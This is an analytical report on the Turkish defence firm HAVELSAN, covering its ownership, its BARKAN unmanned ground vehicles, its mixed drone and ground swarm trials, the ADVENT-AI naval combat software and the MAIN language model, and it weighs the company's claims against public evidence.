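# HAVELSAN's AI, simulation and unmanned ground vehicle programmes

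## HAVELSAN, its customers and the idea of digital troops

HAVELSAN is a Turkish defence software company based in Ankara. It develops command-and-control systems, naval combat software and simulators, and since 2020 has also worked on unmanned vehicles for land, air and sea. In 2021 the company grouped much of this work under the name "digital troops", its term for soldiers, unmanned vehicles and command software that work as one networked unit. The Turkish military has since received some of the vehicles. How much of the networked unit exists is less clear, partly because most public information comes from the company and the state bodies that own it and buy from it.

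### The company and its owner

The Air Force Foundation set up HAVELSAN in 1982 as a Turkish-American company called HAVELSAN-Aydin to maintain the Turkish Air Force's radars, according to *Havelsan Hava Elektronik A.S. (Turkiye)*, a company profile from the business database EMIS. The foreign shareholders left in 1985. In 1997 the company added training and C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance).

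HAVELSAN's present owner, the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation, gives a different founding purpose. According to the foundation's annual report, *2023 Faaliyet Raporu*, HAVELSAN was founded in 1982 to develop software-intensive systems for command and control, training, simulation and communications. This description fits the company today, but the radar account is more specific and probably closer to what happened.

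The foundation itself grew out of the disputes over Cyprus. In 1964 some of Turkey's allies obstructed its use of defence equipment, and after the Turkish military operation on the island in 1974 came an arms embargo. Turkish citizens gave money to separate foundations for the army, the navy and the air force, and several defence companies owe their start to those donations. A law of 1987 merged the three foundations into one, as Defence Turkey's *Turkish Armed Forces Foundation Compose Backbone of Turkish Defense Industries* (2021) recounts. (The 98% share that EMIS gives the merged foundation from 1985 therefore predates it by two years; the holder at that point was presumably the air force's foundation.)

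Today HAVELSAN is one of six companies in which the foundation holds more than half the shares. The foundation's board must approve their larger decisions, including buying or selling shares, founding new companies, making big investments or project bids, and borrowing. Its staff review the companies every quarter. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan chairs the trustees. Haluk Görgün chairs the executive board and also heads the SSB, the Presidency of Defence Industries, which buys weapons for the Turkish state and funds their development. Both men still held these posts in 2026, according to SAHA EXPO's *TSKGV*, the foundation's profile for an Istanbul defence fair. Because Görgün leads both HAVELSAN's state buyer and the board of its majority owner, the SSB's praise for a HAVELSAN product is not independent.

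HAVELSAN's general manager, Mehmet Akif Nacar, says the company has more than 2,800 staff, about 80% of them engineers, and exports to ten countries on four continents. Hür Haber's *KAAN ve HÜRJET'e yerli güç! HAVELSAN önemli bir başarıya imza attı* (2026) reported these figures in November 2026. The company's own exhibitor profile, IDEF's *HAVELSAN HAVA ELEKTRONİK SAN. VE TİC. A.Ş*, lists a "presence" in nearly 30 countries, which may include countries where it has only an office or a local partner. HAVELSAN opened its newest office in Cyberjaya, Malaysia, in December 2026 and signed a cooperation agreement with the Malaysian group Boustead, according to Haber's *HAVELSAN'dan Malezya'da stratejik hamle! Yeni bölge merkezi ve savunma anlaşması* (2026).

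HAVELSAN's exports are modest in value. Daily Sabah's *Defense powerhouses strengthen Türkiye's industry export picture* puts them at about $78 million, which placed the company 258th by exports in the Istanbul Chamber of Industry's ranking of the country's 500 largest industrial firms. Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense companies gain greater weight in Turkish industry* reports that HAVELSAN rose in the chamber's 2025 list, which ranks firms by net sales from production. It remains small beside its sister company ASELSAN, a defence electronics firm whose 2025 revenue Breaking Defense's *Turkey's Aselsan sees over $4 billion in revenue* (2026) puts at $4.11 billion. In 2019 HAVELSAN ranked 99th among the world's hundred largest defence companies. When the foundation celebrated its companies' places in the 2023 edition of that ranking, it named three companies, but not HAVELSAN.

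Al Defaiya's *HAVELSAN Showcases ADVENT-AI and BARKAN 3 for the First Time* (2026) lists five main lines of business: command and control and defence technologies, information and communication technology, unmanned platforms, simulation and training, and cybersecurity. SAHA EXPO's *HAVELSAN A.Ş* gives the company's customers as the armed forces, public bodies and private firms, in Turkey and abroad, and places its headquarters in Ankara's Çankaya district. Much of what HAVELSAN sells is unrelated to robots. It wrote a graphics library for KAAN, the Turkish fighter aircraft, and in 2025 it exported planning software for military data networks to NATO, as Nacar said in Anadolu Ajansı's *HAVELSAN Genel Müdürü Nacar*. In July 2025 it signed a cooperation agreement for KOVAN, its business management system, with a technology company backed by OYAK (OYAK, 2025). Unmanned vehicles are a recent addition,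 and the foundation's 2023 report describes HAVELSAN's work in a full paragraph without mentioning them.

### From a military need to a delivered vehicle

A Turkish weapons programme usually starts when one of the services states a requirement through the General Staff and the Ministry of National Defence. A committee under the President decides whether to go ahead, and whether to buy a finished product or have one developed. The SSB then chooses a contractor, negotiates the specification and the price, and signs the contract. Much of the money comes from the Defence Industry Support Fund. The foundation, TSKGV, also contributes to the fund and reports a transfer of 350 million lira in 2023 for projects the defence ministry had selected. The contractor builds prototypes, the SSB and the future users test them against the specification, and deliveries follow once the state accepts the result.

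Companies can also develop a product before they have a contract and show it at defence fairs, so it is easy to misread how far a programme has progressed. A machine on display may have no buyer. A contract creates an obligation, and HAVELSAN and the SSB signed one for the BARKAN 3 ground vehicle at a fair in May 2026, according to the Turkish defence site Yüzde 100 Yerli. Even a delivery may consist of only a few vehicles for trials. In March 2023 Nacar said that a small number of vehicles of an earlier BARKAN version would enter the inventory, and that mass production would follow based on the test results.

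HAVELSAN leaves much of the hardware manufacturing to other companies. *Havelsan Currently Testing Joint Swarm Operations* (Sivasankaran, 2024) quotes Şevket Ünal, the company's vice president for international business: "As a software company, we are independent of the platform manufacturer." A platform here is the bare vehicle, vessel or aircraft. The clearest examples are two vessels, SANCAR, which HAVELSAN developed with the Yonca shipyard, and ZIPKIN, which it developed with the boatbuilder VN Yachting. This arrangement spares HAVELSAN the cost of shipyards and vehicle plants and lets its engineers reuse navigation and command software across machines.

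Ünal goes further and says the software can work with any unmanned vehicle from any company in any country. This is plausible as a design policy, but someone still has to connect the software to each new vehicle's steering, sensors and radios, and good software will not make poor sensors detect more.

### What the terms mean

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or it steers itself. Under remote control, an operator watches the camera picture and drives the vehicle over a radio link. Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a stated function without an operator's input. A UGV might find its own way around a ditch to a point on the map, yet depend on a person to recognise a target and to fire, so describing it as autonomous requires naming the function.

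Command and control means locating one's own and opposing forces, deciding what to do, and passing on orders. A command-and-control system is the software and communications equipment people use to do this. HAVELSAN sold such systems long before it had a vehicle of its own.

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate their actions, so ten drones flown independently are not a swarm. In a mixed swarm (HAVELSAN also says "joint" or "hybrid"), different types of machines, such as ground vehicles and drones, share tasks under common software.

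Suppose three drones have to search a field. Under central control, a command post divides the field into three strips and assigns one to each drone. If a drone fails, the post redraws the strips. Under distributed control, the drones divide the field among themselves, and if one stops responding, the other two take over its strip. Central control lets one person see the whole plan and stop it, but the plan suffers if the enemy jams the link to the post. A distributed swarm can continue without the post, but it still needs links between the drones, and its behaviour is harder to predict. HAVELSAN seldom specifies in its publicity which kind of control it means. Defense News reported that a single operations centre ran the company's entire August 2023 trial near Ankara, which suggests central control at least at the top.

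### Digital troops and the three pillars

HAVELSAN introduced its digital troops concept in August 2021 at IDEF, a defence fair in Istanbul that the company's majority owner organises. According to Shephard Media's *IDEF 2021* (2021), the concept joins soldiers, vehicles and technology in one battlefield network and rests on three principles, the first being the company's training and simulation technology. At the press conference, Muhittin Solmaz, then deputy general manager, instead described the goal as getting aerial and ground vehicles to work together. TurDef's *HAVELSAN's Digital Troops are presented at IDEF* noted that people could also join the network, but HAVELSAN did not present that part at the fair.

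By August 2023 there was a fuller version, which Defense News set out as three pillars:

- **Training by simulation.** Soldiers prepare for an operation in HAVELSAN's simulators before they go into the field.
- **Wearable equipment.** A mechanical skeleton helps the soldier carry heavy loads, move faster and use heavier weapons. The soldier can also talk to teammates and unmanned vehicles, share locations and hand out tasks.
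- **Networked unmanned systems.** Vehicles on the ground and in the air join the equipped soldier and a command centre in one system, so that one person can direct several machines and fewer soldiers need to take part.

The concept depends on the third pillar, which includes the second, because without a soldier who can send and receive data, the network connects only machines and a headquarters. HAVELSAN also wanted to add SANCAR and to manage everything through ADVENT, its combat management system for warships.

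The pillars have fared very differently. HAVELSAN already had an established simulation business when it made simulation a pillar, so simulator sales are weak evidence that the concept has advanced. A simulator in which soldiers rehearse with the same mix of machines they will later command would be better evidence. The closest example on record is a display at IDEF 2025, where HAVELSAN planned to show its land, air and sea vehicles operating together in interactive simulations, according to its announcement, *Defence Reimagined* (2025). The display was a demonstration for visitors, and the announcement does not mention using it to train soldiers.

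The wearable pillar has the least public evidence behind it, and even the description is unreliable. Defense News described the skeleton as ten times the size of an average soldier, presumably a mistake for strength or load. A year later, in the interview with Sivasankaran, Ünal described something much lighter: sensors carried by the soldier so that headquarters can track his location and health and keep him informed about his surroundings. On the public evidence this pillar is still an intention, with no named product, contract or trial of either the skeleton or the sensors. The company may have work it does not discuss; it declined to tell Defense News about future developments, citing confidentiality.

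Only the third pillar has produced new hardware that customers have taken. The Turkish military received the BARKAN ground vehicle in 2022, and HAVELSAN sold its BAHA drone to an African country in July 2023. Ünal claimed in 2024 that the company's aerial and ground vehicles were the only ones in the Turkish Armed Forces' inventory. This cannot be right for aircraft as stated, because Turkish forces had flown Bayraktar drones for years, but he may have meant a narrower class. In the same conversation, he conceded that the armed forces "use UAVs and UGVs separately" (drones and unmanned ground vehicles). He expected this to change soon, with large deployments within a couple of years. So as of October 2024, the military had the components of the third pillar but did not yet use them together, as the concept requires.

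HAVELSAN's definition of digital troops has shifted towards what the company can show. Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense firm Havelsan counts days for 'digital troops'* (2023) included wearable technology alongside command centres and swarms in the air, on land and under water. The 2025 announcement described digital troops as land, air and sea vehicles operating together. In May 2026, Al Defaiya described a "Digital Troop vision" in which unmanned platforms share data and support one another, and the description no longer included the soldier's equipment.

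Even in this reduced form, digital troops depend on different kinds of machine sharing information. This distinguishes them from the robots that bomb-disposal teams have used for decades, where one operator drives one machine and only that operator sees the camera feed, and from swarms of identical drones, in which any member can replace any other. In Ünal's example, a drone spots a suspicious object from above and passes the information to a ground vehicle, which drives there and "takes care of it". Combining them is useful because the drone cannot deal with the object and the vehicle would be slow to find it. It is also an engineering problem, because two machines with different sensors, speeds and views of the terrain have to place the object at the same location.

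Six machines come up repeatedly in HAVELSAN's accounts:

- BARKAN is an armed UGV, now in its third version.
- KAPGAN is a UGV of the class Medium 2, a Turkish size label that has no bearing on autonomy.
- BAHA is a drone that takes off and lands vertically and flies below the clouds.
- BULUT is a separate drone, which HAVELSAN scheduled for live demonstration in 2025.
- POYRAZ is another drone, which Sivasankaran includes in the company's range.
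- SANCAR is an armed unmanned surface vessel, whose commissioning HAVELSAN announced in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense.

The 2025 announcement suggests that BULUT is neither a new name for BAHA nor its successor. HAVELSAN scheduled both for the same demonstration area, so BULUT had not replaced BAHA by then, and the company did not present it as a successor. BULUT is easily mistaken for either because *bulut* is Turkish for "cloud" and BAHA abbreviates a phrase meaning "sub-cloud unmanned aerial vehicle".

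## The BARKAN ground vehicles and their work with drones

In an English-language press release of May 2025, which Joint Forces News' *BARKAN UGV Entering Mass-Production* (2025) reprinted, HAVELSAN described BARKAN as a "medium-class Level 1 autonomous unmanned ground vehicle". "Medium-class Level 1" refers to the vehicle's size. Readers could mistake "Level 1" for an official grade of autonomy, because carmakers number the stages of driving automation in a similar way.

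The "first level" in the project's Turkish name almost certainly refers to a level within the medium class, not a level of autonomy. İsmail Demir, then head of the SSB, wrote in June 2021 about the *Orta Sınıf 1. Seviye İnsansız Kara Aracı* ("medium class, first level unmanned ground vehicle") project, as Haber.aero reported. The name does not contain the word "autonomous". The SSB was then comparing prototypes from four companies, and it judged autonomy as a separate category, alongside general inspection, mobility, firing and performance, according to C4ISRNet. Daily Sabah's *Mass production to begin on Turkish mini tank* reported that the SSB gave the contract for the second level of the medium class to ASELSAN.

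The SSB's light class, which covers its smallest robots, has three levels, for vehicles under 1, 3 and 6 kg, according to Defence Turkey's *UGVs to Actively Assist Security Units in Theater* (2020). A higher level does not always mean more autonomy, since a second-level vehicle can run fully autonomously if necessary, while the heavier third-level vehicles are semi-autonomous at most.

### Three versions of BARKAN, and KAPGAN

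HAVELSAN has enlarged BARKAN twice, lengthening it from 140 cm in the first version to 270 cm in the third. It is still only about a metre high, which helps it stay behind cover.

The table's data for the first version come from HAVELSAN's brochure in TurDef's *Autonomous UGV System BARKAN*, a later datasheet (Quantum3D's *UGV Datasheet*, 2022) and a comparison by Azman (2026). The BARKAN 2 data come mainly from Army Recognition's *Havelsan from Türkiye integrates swarm loitering munition launcher on Barkan 2* (2024), and the BARKAN 3 data mainly from Army Recognition's *HAVELSAN's BARKAN 3 Armed UGV Positions Türkiye at the Forefront* (2026). KAPGAN's weight comes from Gosselin-Malo's *Havelsan's new UGV has swarming capability in mind* (2022), its speed from Middle East Forum's *Turkey Seeks Repeat of Drone Success Story for Land Systems*, and the information on its gun from Overt Defense's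 *Turkey's Newest Unmanned Ground Vehicle Kapgan Completes Its First Test-Fire* (2023). Lidar sensors measure distances with laser pulses. A loitering munition is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target.

| | Weight without payload | Payload | Top speed | Endurance | Weapons fitted or offered | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARKAN 1 | 380–400 kg | 200 or 350 kg | 13 km/h | over 3 hours, or 8 | 7.62 mm machine gun | Cameras on all four sides |
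| BARKAN 2 | 750 kg | 400 kg, or 200–600 kg by configuration | 13 km/h | about 5 hours | 7.62 mm machine gun, 40 mm grenade launcher, METE laser-guided missile, loitering munitions | Cameras and lidar |
| BARKAN 3 | 1,000 kg | 200–250 kg | 25 km/h | up to 5 hours at full payload | 7.62 or 12.7 mm machine gun, KAROK anti-tank missile | 10 cameras, a stereo camera, up to three lidars, radar |
| KAPGAN | 1,400 kg | – | over 25 km/h | – | 30 mm cannon | Day and night cameras |

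The first version's endurance is the least certain figure. The brochure gives more than three hours, while the datasheet gives eight for a vehicle of the same weight. The Polish outlet Altair also reports about eight. Both figures may be right under different conditions, because driving with a full load drains a battery much faster than stationary surveillance, and the datasheet lists an optional hybrid power unit.

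BARKAN 3 is the heaviest of the three versions, yet its payload is roughly half the 400 kg usually given for BARKAN 2. Army Recognition nevertheless reports that its bigger body makes room for heavier weapons. The new payload figure may exclude equipment that the older figures included, but the published data are not enough to confirm this.

Sources also differ on BARKAN 3's class, which is more likely Medium 2 than Medium 1. Azman put it in Medium 1 shortly before the fair where HAVELSAN unveiled it, then moved it to Medium 2 during the fair, in *SAHA EXPO 2026* (2026). Army Recognition also puts it in Medium 2. HAVELSAN had released no data on the vehicle when Azman's first article appeared, so Azman had presumably carried the Medium 1 label over from BARKAN 2.

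KAPGAN has also changed class. Demir introduced it in October 2022 as a "Heavy Class" vehicle, according to Overt Defense's *SAHA EXPO 2022* (2022), but four months later Daily Sabah (2023) listed it as Medium 2 and BARKAN as Medium 1. Gosselin-Malo reports that it has eight wheels, while Azman reports six. HAVELSAN first expected KAPGAN to enter Turkish service before 2024, then in 2024, but there is no public record of a delivery. BARKAN 3 now has a similar top speed and can carry anti-tank missiles, so it may have taken over part of KAPGAN's planned role.

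### Driving without an operator

A person decides where BARKAN should go, even when it drives itself. HAVELSAN's list of autonomous functions has changed little since the first version. It says the vehicle can patrol, plan and replan its route, avoid obstacles, follow a leader, travel in a convoy and return to its starting point if it loses contact. The company has published little about the software, but ground robots with these sensors generally work as follows.

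The operator marks a destination or a patrol route on a map, and the vehicle works out its own position. Satellite navigation is enough for this in open country, but if an enemy jams it, the vehicle has to estimate its movement another way, such as by tracking fixed objects with its cameras and lidar. In a press release carried in Joint Forces News' *HAVELSAN BARKAN Version 3 Contract Amendment* (2026), HAVELSAN claims that BARKAN 3 can operate without satellite navigation but does not explain how. It is unclear whether the first version could do this. Its brochure lists a "GPS Standalone Task", which could mean a task with GPS alone or one without it.

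Next, the sensors measure the ground ahead. A stereo camera judges distance by comparing pictures from two lenses. Lidar adds a more exact three-dimensional outline, and radar keeps working in dust or fog. From these measurements the software works out which ground that particular vehicle can cross. BARKAN 3 can climb a step of up to 35 cm, but BARKAN 2 must go round anything higher than 25 cm. The software then chooses a path and keeps checking it, planning another route if something such as a fallen tree blocks the way.

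It is hard to tell how well BARKAN drives itself. *İnsansız Kara Aracı BARKAN Zorlu Koşullarda 1000 Kilometreyi Aştı*, an article on the site Yüzde 100 Yerli, reports that the vehicle has covered more than 1,000 km in difficult conditions, but the distance does not show how much of the driving an operator did. The SSB tested autonomy in 2021 but kept the details confidential. When HAVELSAN unveiled BARKAN 3, its engineers were still tuning the driving and autonomy software to the new body.

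They were also adapting the remote control panel for two consoles, to separate driving from payload control. If each console needs its own operator, BARKAN 3 will require two people during a complex mission, whereas HAVELSAN's digital troops concept is meant to let one person direct several machines. None of the driving functions controls the weapon, and OECD's *AI-Enabled Military Ground Vehicle BARKAN 3 Unveiled in Turkey* (2026) notes that the vehicle does not currently fire autonomously.

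Operators can connect to BARKAN by radio, over the mobile phone network or through a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, but it is only 150 m long. The radio link needs a clear line of sight, and its stated range is over 1 km for BARKAN 1, 5 km for BARKAN 2 and 2 km for BARKAN 3. HAVELSAN may have accepted a shorter range in the newer BARKAN 3 in exchange for its new anti-jamming system, or it may have measured the range more cautiously. HAVELSAN is also working on ways to extend the link from high ground and rooftops.

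If the link fails, the vehicle should drive back to its starting point. It needs to know its position to do this, so the hardest case is when an enemy jams the radio and satellite navigation together. Returning can also be the wrong response, such as when soldiers are relying on the vehicle for cover or when its tracks would lead an enemy to the operator. The published descriptions do not specify how long BARKAN waits before it turns back, or whether the operator can set it beforehand to stop and wait.

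### Contracts, deliveries and use

HAVELSAN designed BARKAN in 2020 and first ran it at the end of that year, according to *Turkey's Havelsan tests robots, drone swarm for Digital Troop concept* (Ozberk, 2023). By June 2021 it was competing in the SSB's trials against vehicles from ASELSAN, Best Group and Elektroland, all with the same ASELSAN weapon station. All four companies later signed declarations of intent for mass production, at a ceremony where Demir complained that Turkey's progress with ground vehicles had been too slow, as Haber.aero's *İnsansız kara araçları seri üretime hazırlanıyor* reported. Daily Sabah (2021) dates the signing to 9 November 2021. The declarations were not orders, and the contract under which HAVELSAN now delivers BARKANs, BOİKA-1, followed more than three years later, on 7 January 2025.

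The military had some vehicles before then, but sources disagree about when it got them. Ozberk reported in August 2023 that HAVELSAN had delivered BARKAN in 2022 and that the vehicle had reached initial operating capability, the stage at which the first users can operate it in a limited way. HAVELSAN says BARKAN entered the inventory in 2023. Daily Sabah's *Turkish army adds domestic unmanned ground vehicle Barkan to inventory* (2023) announced in July of that year that both BARKAN 1 and BARKAN 2 had entered the inventory. A later Daily Sabah article says this happened at the end of 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the July report.

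In March 2023, Nacar still spoke of BARKAN's entry into the military's inventory as a future event. Most likely, soldiers had a few vehicles for trials in 2022 and the military formally added BARKAN to its inventory around July 2023.

HAVELSAN announced mass production in May 2025, after a decision by the SSB. Army Recognition's *Technology* (2025) traces the news to a Turkish report of 17 May, six days before the company's press release. By May 2026, BARKAN 2 deliveries were largely complete, according to *Autonomous Units Continue to Develop* (2026), another article on Yüzde 100 Yerli. Army Recognition reported that acceptance work on the BARKAN 2 was finished.

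On 5 May 2026 HAVELSAN and the SSB signed an agreement for BARKAN 3. Yüzde 100 Yerli reported it as a new procurement contract, but HAVELSAN calls it a "contract amendment", and Army Recognition places the deliveries of both BARKAN 2 and BARKAN 3 under BOİKA-1. An amendment may only change which version the army receives under an existing order, without adding vehicles. According to Army Recognition, the agreement followed additional requirements from the users.

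Five months later, BARKAN 3 was still awaiting delivery. Nacar said on 2 October 2026 that it would first go to a firing exercise and that deliveries would begin in early 2027 (Balaban, 2026, *HAVELSAN'dan Gövde Gösterisi*).

The exercise was Ateş Serbest-2026, a firepower display that the Turkish armed forces held at Polatlı, near Ankara. BARKAN hit its assigned targets with a remote-controlled 12.7 mm weapon, according to Anadolu Agency's *HAVELSAN sistemleri Ateş Serbest-2026 Tatbikatı'nda yeteneklerini sergiledi* (2026). The agency did not name the version. Nacar's announcement suggests it was BARKAN 3, but HAVELSAN had fitted 12.7 mm weapons to earlier vehicles too, and the agency's figure of eight hours' endurance matches the 2022 datasheet better than the data for BARKAN 3. The agency did not give the number of shots or hits, so its report shows that the weapon works on the vehicle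 but provides little evidence of its accuracy. Later that month HAVELSAN also sent BARKAN to the TURNAs-2026 exercise, according to Kalaycı's *HAVELSAN, TURNAs-2026 Tatbikatı'nda İnsansız Sistemler Sergiledi* (2026).

There is no public figure for how many BARKANs the SSB has ordered or the military has received. Little has been published about their use in real operations either. HAVELSAN claimed in its 2025 press release that BARKAN had achieved "successful outcomes in all activities within real operational zones", without naming a place, a date or a unit. Outsiders cannot verify this perfect record, which would be remarkable for any new vehicle. SSB's *Unmanned Land Vehicle (ULV) Projects* lists reconnaissance, logistics and combat among the current uses of such vehicles but does not mention BARKAN.

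The changes between versions are better evidence of use. HAVELSAN built the stronger BARKAN 2 after feedback from users, and enlarged BARKAN 3 to meet the requirements of the Turkish Land Forces. So soldiers have probably worked with the vehicles long enough to find their limits, though this may have been in trials rather than operations.

### Mixed swarms, from Kalecik to 2026

TurDef's *HAVELSAN Combined Unmanned Systems in Swarm Technology* reported an early test in which drones took off around a BARKAN, flew to a target and came back without remote control. In August 2023 HAVELSAN tried something closer to a shared task with two BARKANs, two BAHA drones and five smaller drones at a drone test centre in Kalecik, near Ankara.

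Nacar described the sequence in TurDef's *HAVELSAN's Various Digital Troops Perform Joint Operation*. A commander in the operations centre ordered the BAHAs to search from the air. When they found a target, they reported it to the commander, who sent the BARKANs there. The five small drones then flew to the same area and searched it further. (Ozberk credits the first search to two "Pioneer" drones, probably the BAHAs under a mistranslated description.)

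Nacar called this "swarm intelligence", but said that "the head of the swarm is a commander". A person received the reports and decided which machine went where. The software worked at a lower level, where the drones exchanged positions and adjusted their formation. In this trial, HAVELSAN combined central control of the tasks with some distributed control of the flying. It has since demonstrated a swarm that works without a central decision-maker, but that swarm consisted only of POYRAZ drones, according to EDR Magazine's *HAVELSAN showcases autonomous swarm drone capabilities under its "Digital Troops" concept*.

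Kalecik is still the best public example of digital troops at work, because one kind of machine was given a task based on what another had found. The accounts leave out much that a buyer would want to know, including whether software or a person watching the video recognised the targets, whether the BARKANs drove themselves or had remote drivers, and how many operators sat in the centre. Neither TurDef nor Ozberk mentions jamming. Nacar said the company would go on to test "in more challenging conditions", which suggests that the conditions at Kalecik were fairly easy.

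HAVELSAN later tested BARKAN again, alongside a swarm of POYRAZ drones and the larger BULUT. In *HAVELSAN Tests Swarm Teaming with POYRAZ Quadcopter UAVs*, Azman infers from their equipment that BULUT was the main observer and BARKAN the ground element. Azman sees the test as a demonstration that should prepare for more capable drones.

In May 2026 Ünal, the vice president, said of the company's mixed swarm, "Now we just started with eight units," and added that future swarms would have "tens of units", in Breaking Defense's *Havelsan unveils Barkan 3 unmanned ground vehicle*. HAVELSAN had used nine at Kalecik almost three years earlier. The newer swarm may well be more capable, since eight machines that divide up the work themselves would be harder to achieve than nine that wait for a commander, but Ünal did not explain what the eight did.

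In the Kalecik arrangement, every find goes to one commander, who picks a machine to send. This is manageable with two BAHAs and two BARKANs, but with thirty machines, reports could arrive faster than one person can handle them. To grow to tens of units, HAVELSAN would need either more commanders or software that assigns some of the tasks. It has not shown publicly that its software can assign tasks to ground vehicles and drones together.

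Ünal also told Breaking Defense that joint swarming between BARKAN 3 and the company's drones, including BAHA and Bozbey, was "ready for deployment" and could enter service in 2026. HAVELSAN had made a similar claim in April 2023, when it announced that its digital troops were ready for "the real mission", according to Joint Forces News' *HAVELSAN Digital Troops Ready For Real Mission* (2023). It tested the operations centre at Kalecik four months later. A year and a half after the announcement, Ünal told Sivasankaran that joint swarm operations were still being tested.

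The claim of 2026 also conflicts with BARKAN 3's schedule. In May the vehicle had not yet passed its acceptance tests, and Nacar says the first deliveries will not come until 2027. HAVELSAN could lend the army prototypes or use BARKAN 2 instead, but a regular unit cannot field a BARKAN 3 swarm in 2026 if no BARKAN 3s have been delivered. At Ateş Serbest-2026, where BULUT and BARKAN both took part, Anadolu Agency described BULUT's reconnaissance and BARKAN's firing as separate activities and did not report that one had found targets for the other.

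"Ready for deployment" is more plausibly a sales claim, meaning that the software works in HAVELSAN's demonstrations and that the company would accept an order. The SSB has a research project for a swarm of air, land and naval vehicles controlled from a single station. The SSB's *Joint Swarm Capability Acquisition (Toraman) Project* does not name a contractor and describes the swarm as still "to be developed".

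## AI in command and control, and who decides to fire

HAVELSAN uses AI both to advise people and to carry out attacks. In its warship software, AI might mark a boat as suspicious, and an officer then decides what to do. In the attack drones HAVELSAN demonstrated in January 2026, software handled the approach and the attack without further input from an operator. Company statements about "AI" can refer to either use. Ünal, the vice president, told Breaking Defense in May 2026 that HAVELSAN was adding AI to its combat management systems and to digital troops. To judge who controls a weapon, readers need to know whether a person must act between the software's output and the shot.

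### ADVENT and ADVENT-AI

ADVENT, HAVELSAN's combat management system, merges the partial views from a warship's radars, cameras and data links into one picture for the crew. In systems of this kind, software combines repeated radar detections of an object into a track, which records its position, course and speed. With the software's help, the crew then works out whether the object is a friend or an enemy, ranks the threats, chooses a weapon and gives the order to fire.

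HAVELSAN developed the ADVENT combat management system with the Turkish navy's research centre. Nine countries, including Turkey, had the system by August 2025, according to ASDNews' *Havelsan Integrates National Artificial Intelligence Into ADVENT Combat Management System*. In 2023 Janes described Targan, a 12.7 mm remote weapon station for Turkish patrol ships, as compatible with ADVENT but able to work from its own operator console.

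HAVELSAN and the research centre unveiled ADVENT-AI, which adds software that interprets the picture, at the SAHA EXPO fair in May 2026. One module checks tracks in real time for unusual patterns. It might flag a boat that leaves a fishing fleet and heads straight for the ship, though the boat may not be hostile. Another module detects and classifies objects on the surface, and HAVELSAN says it works even when an enemy is jamming the ship's electronics. Other modules merge information from different sources into one prioritised picture, warn of dangers to navigation, monitor the system's own performance and accept spoken commands.

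The module most directly related to weapons use predicts how effective naval gunfire will be. HAVELSAN is still developing the models for this, according to SDArabia. A gunnery officer could use the prediction to decide whether to fire now or wait until the target is closer.

HAVELSAN (2026) stated in its press release for the fair that "artificial intelligence does not replace the operator; it supports the operator". SDArabia adds that the final decision remains with the operator. This is a clear commitment about firing, but ADVENT-AI also filters and ranks information. If it ranks a dangerous boat last of ten, the officer may never consider that boat, despite having the final decision.

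Time pressure can also weaken the operator's role. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington where critics raised this problem. Their concern applies to any system that promises shorter reaction times, as ADVENT-AI does, although they were not discussing HAVELSAN. An officer with five seconds to accept or reject a recommendation may refuse it but has hardly any chance to check it. Neither HAVELSAN nor SDArabia gives error rates or response times for ADVENT-AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much checking its advice needs.

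The system is also at an early stage. HAVELSAN presented it as a first phase and demonstrated it in a prepared scenario. The company was testing some modules on platforms such as unmanned vessels and planned to integrate the system more widely in steps. It says ships with ADVENT can receive the new functions through software updates, but it did not name a ship that had them.

### MAIN, the language-model platform

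HAVELSAN launched MAIN (Multifunctional Artificial Intelligence Network) on 1 February 2024. The platform is for organisations that want a language model (software that produces and summarises text) but cannot send their data to an outside provider. The first version had 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and worked mainly in Turkish but also supported English. HAVELSAN chose a small model to reduce the hardware customers would need, according to Marketing Türkiye's *HAVELSAN'ın geliştirdiği yapay zekâ platformu MAIN'in tanıtımı yapıldı*.

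The outlet describes the model as domestic, with an "original architecture" built from open source after a year of research and development. This description leaves unclear whether HAVELSAN trained a new model with open-source tools or adapted one that someone else had trained and released. Either would let MAIN run without a connection to a foreign provider, but only the first would show that HAVELSAN can train a language model from scratch.

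Accounts also differ on whether MAIN uses the internet. ASDNews reports that it can run either on closed networks or over the internet. At launch, it included a tool that gathers information about subjects, people and organisations from websites and social media, which requires an internet connection. TRT World's *Turkish defence firm Havelsan develops secure closed-loop AI system for corporate use* quotes Arif Furkan Mendi, a business development director at HAVELSAN, as saying in 2025 that MAIN worked "without any internet connection whatsoever". He was probably describing the closed installation that he was promoting to public institutions.

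The first known link between MAIN and ADVENT is a maintenance assistant. Technicians can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it finds the relevant instructions and guides them through the steps. By August 2025, HAVELSAN had completed the first phase of testing, in a laboratory, and was working on the second, integrating the assistant into various systems. ASDNews calls the laboratory tests successful but gives no scores or pass criteria.

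Maintenance is a sensible place to start. Language models sometimes give wrong answers confidently, but a technician can check an instruction against the manual before touching the equipment. HAVELSAN also intends MAIN to make recommendations to commanders in real time, which is much riskier because a commander in combat may have neither the time nor an independent source to check the answer. Good laboratory results on maintenance questions would be little evidence that MAIN is reliable in that role.

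It is hard to establish what MAIN consists of today. At launch, HAVELSAN planned to add an image model in the third quarter of 2024 and a speech model in 2025. By mid-2025 it also had models with 70 billion parameters and more, although Mendi mentioned them separately from MAIN. In October 2026, Haber's *Savunmada oyun değiştiren doktrin* (2026) still listed MAIN among the company's main products, as a "national corporate AI platform". Marketing Türkiye, TRT World and ASDNews name no organisation that uses it routinely and report no evaluation against other models. HAVELSAN says it prioritises public and military institutions, which pay for annual licences.

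### Command and control at TURNAs-2026

The TURNAs-2026 exercise in October 2026 used ADVENT COP, command software that HAVELSAN had developed with the navy. By the company's account, which Kalaycı reported, the software combined more than 40 vehicles at sea, underwater, on land and in the air in one operational picture, a shared map of where everyone is. A separate system carried live video from more than 30 unmanned vehicles, and a third product, TALAY, gave access to the naval picture through a web browser. Staff followed the exercise from a tactical control centre.

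To build such a picture, the software must receive position reports from different manufacturers' machines, convert them to a common format and recognise when two sensors have reported the same object. This takes a lot of engineering but little AI, and HAVELSAN does not mention ADVENT-AI in its account. The exercise is good evidence that the company can bring many machines into one network, as digital troops requires, but weaker evidence that the machines share tasks.

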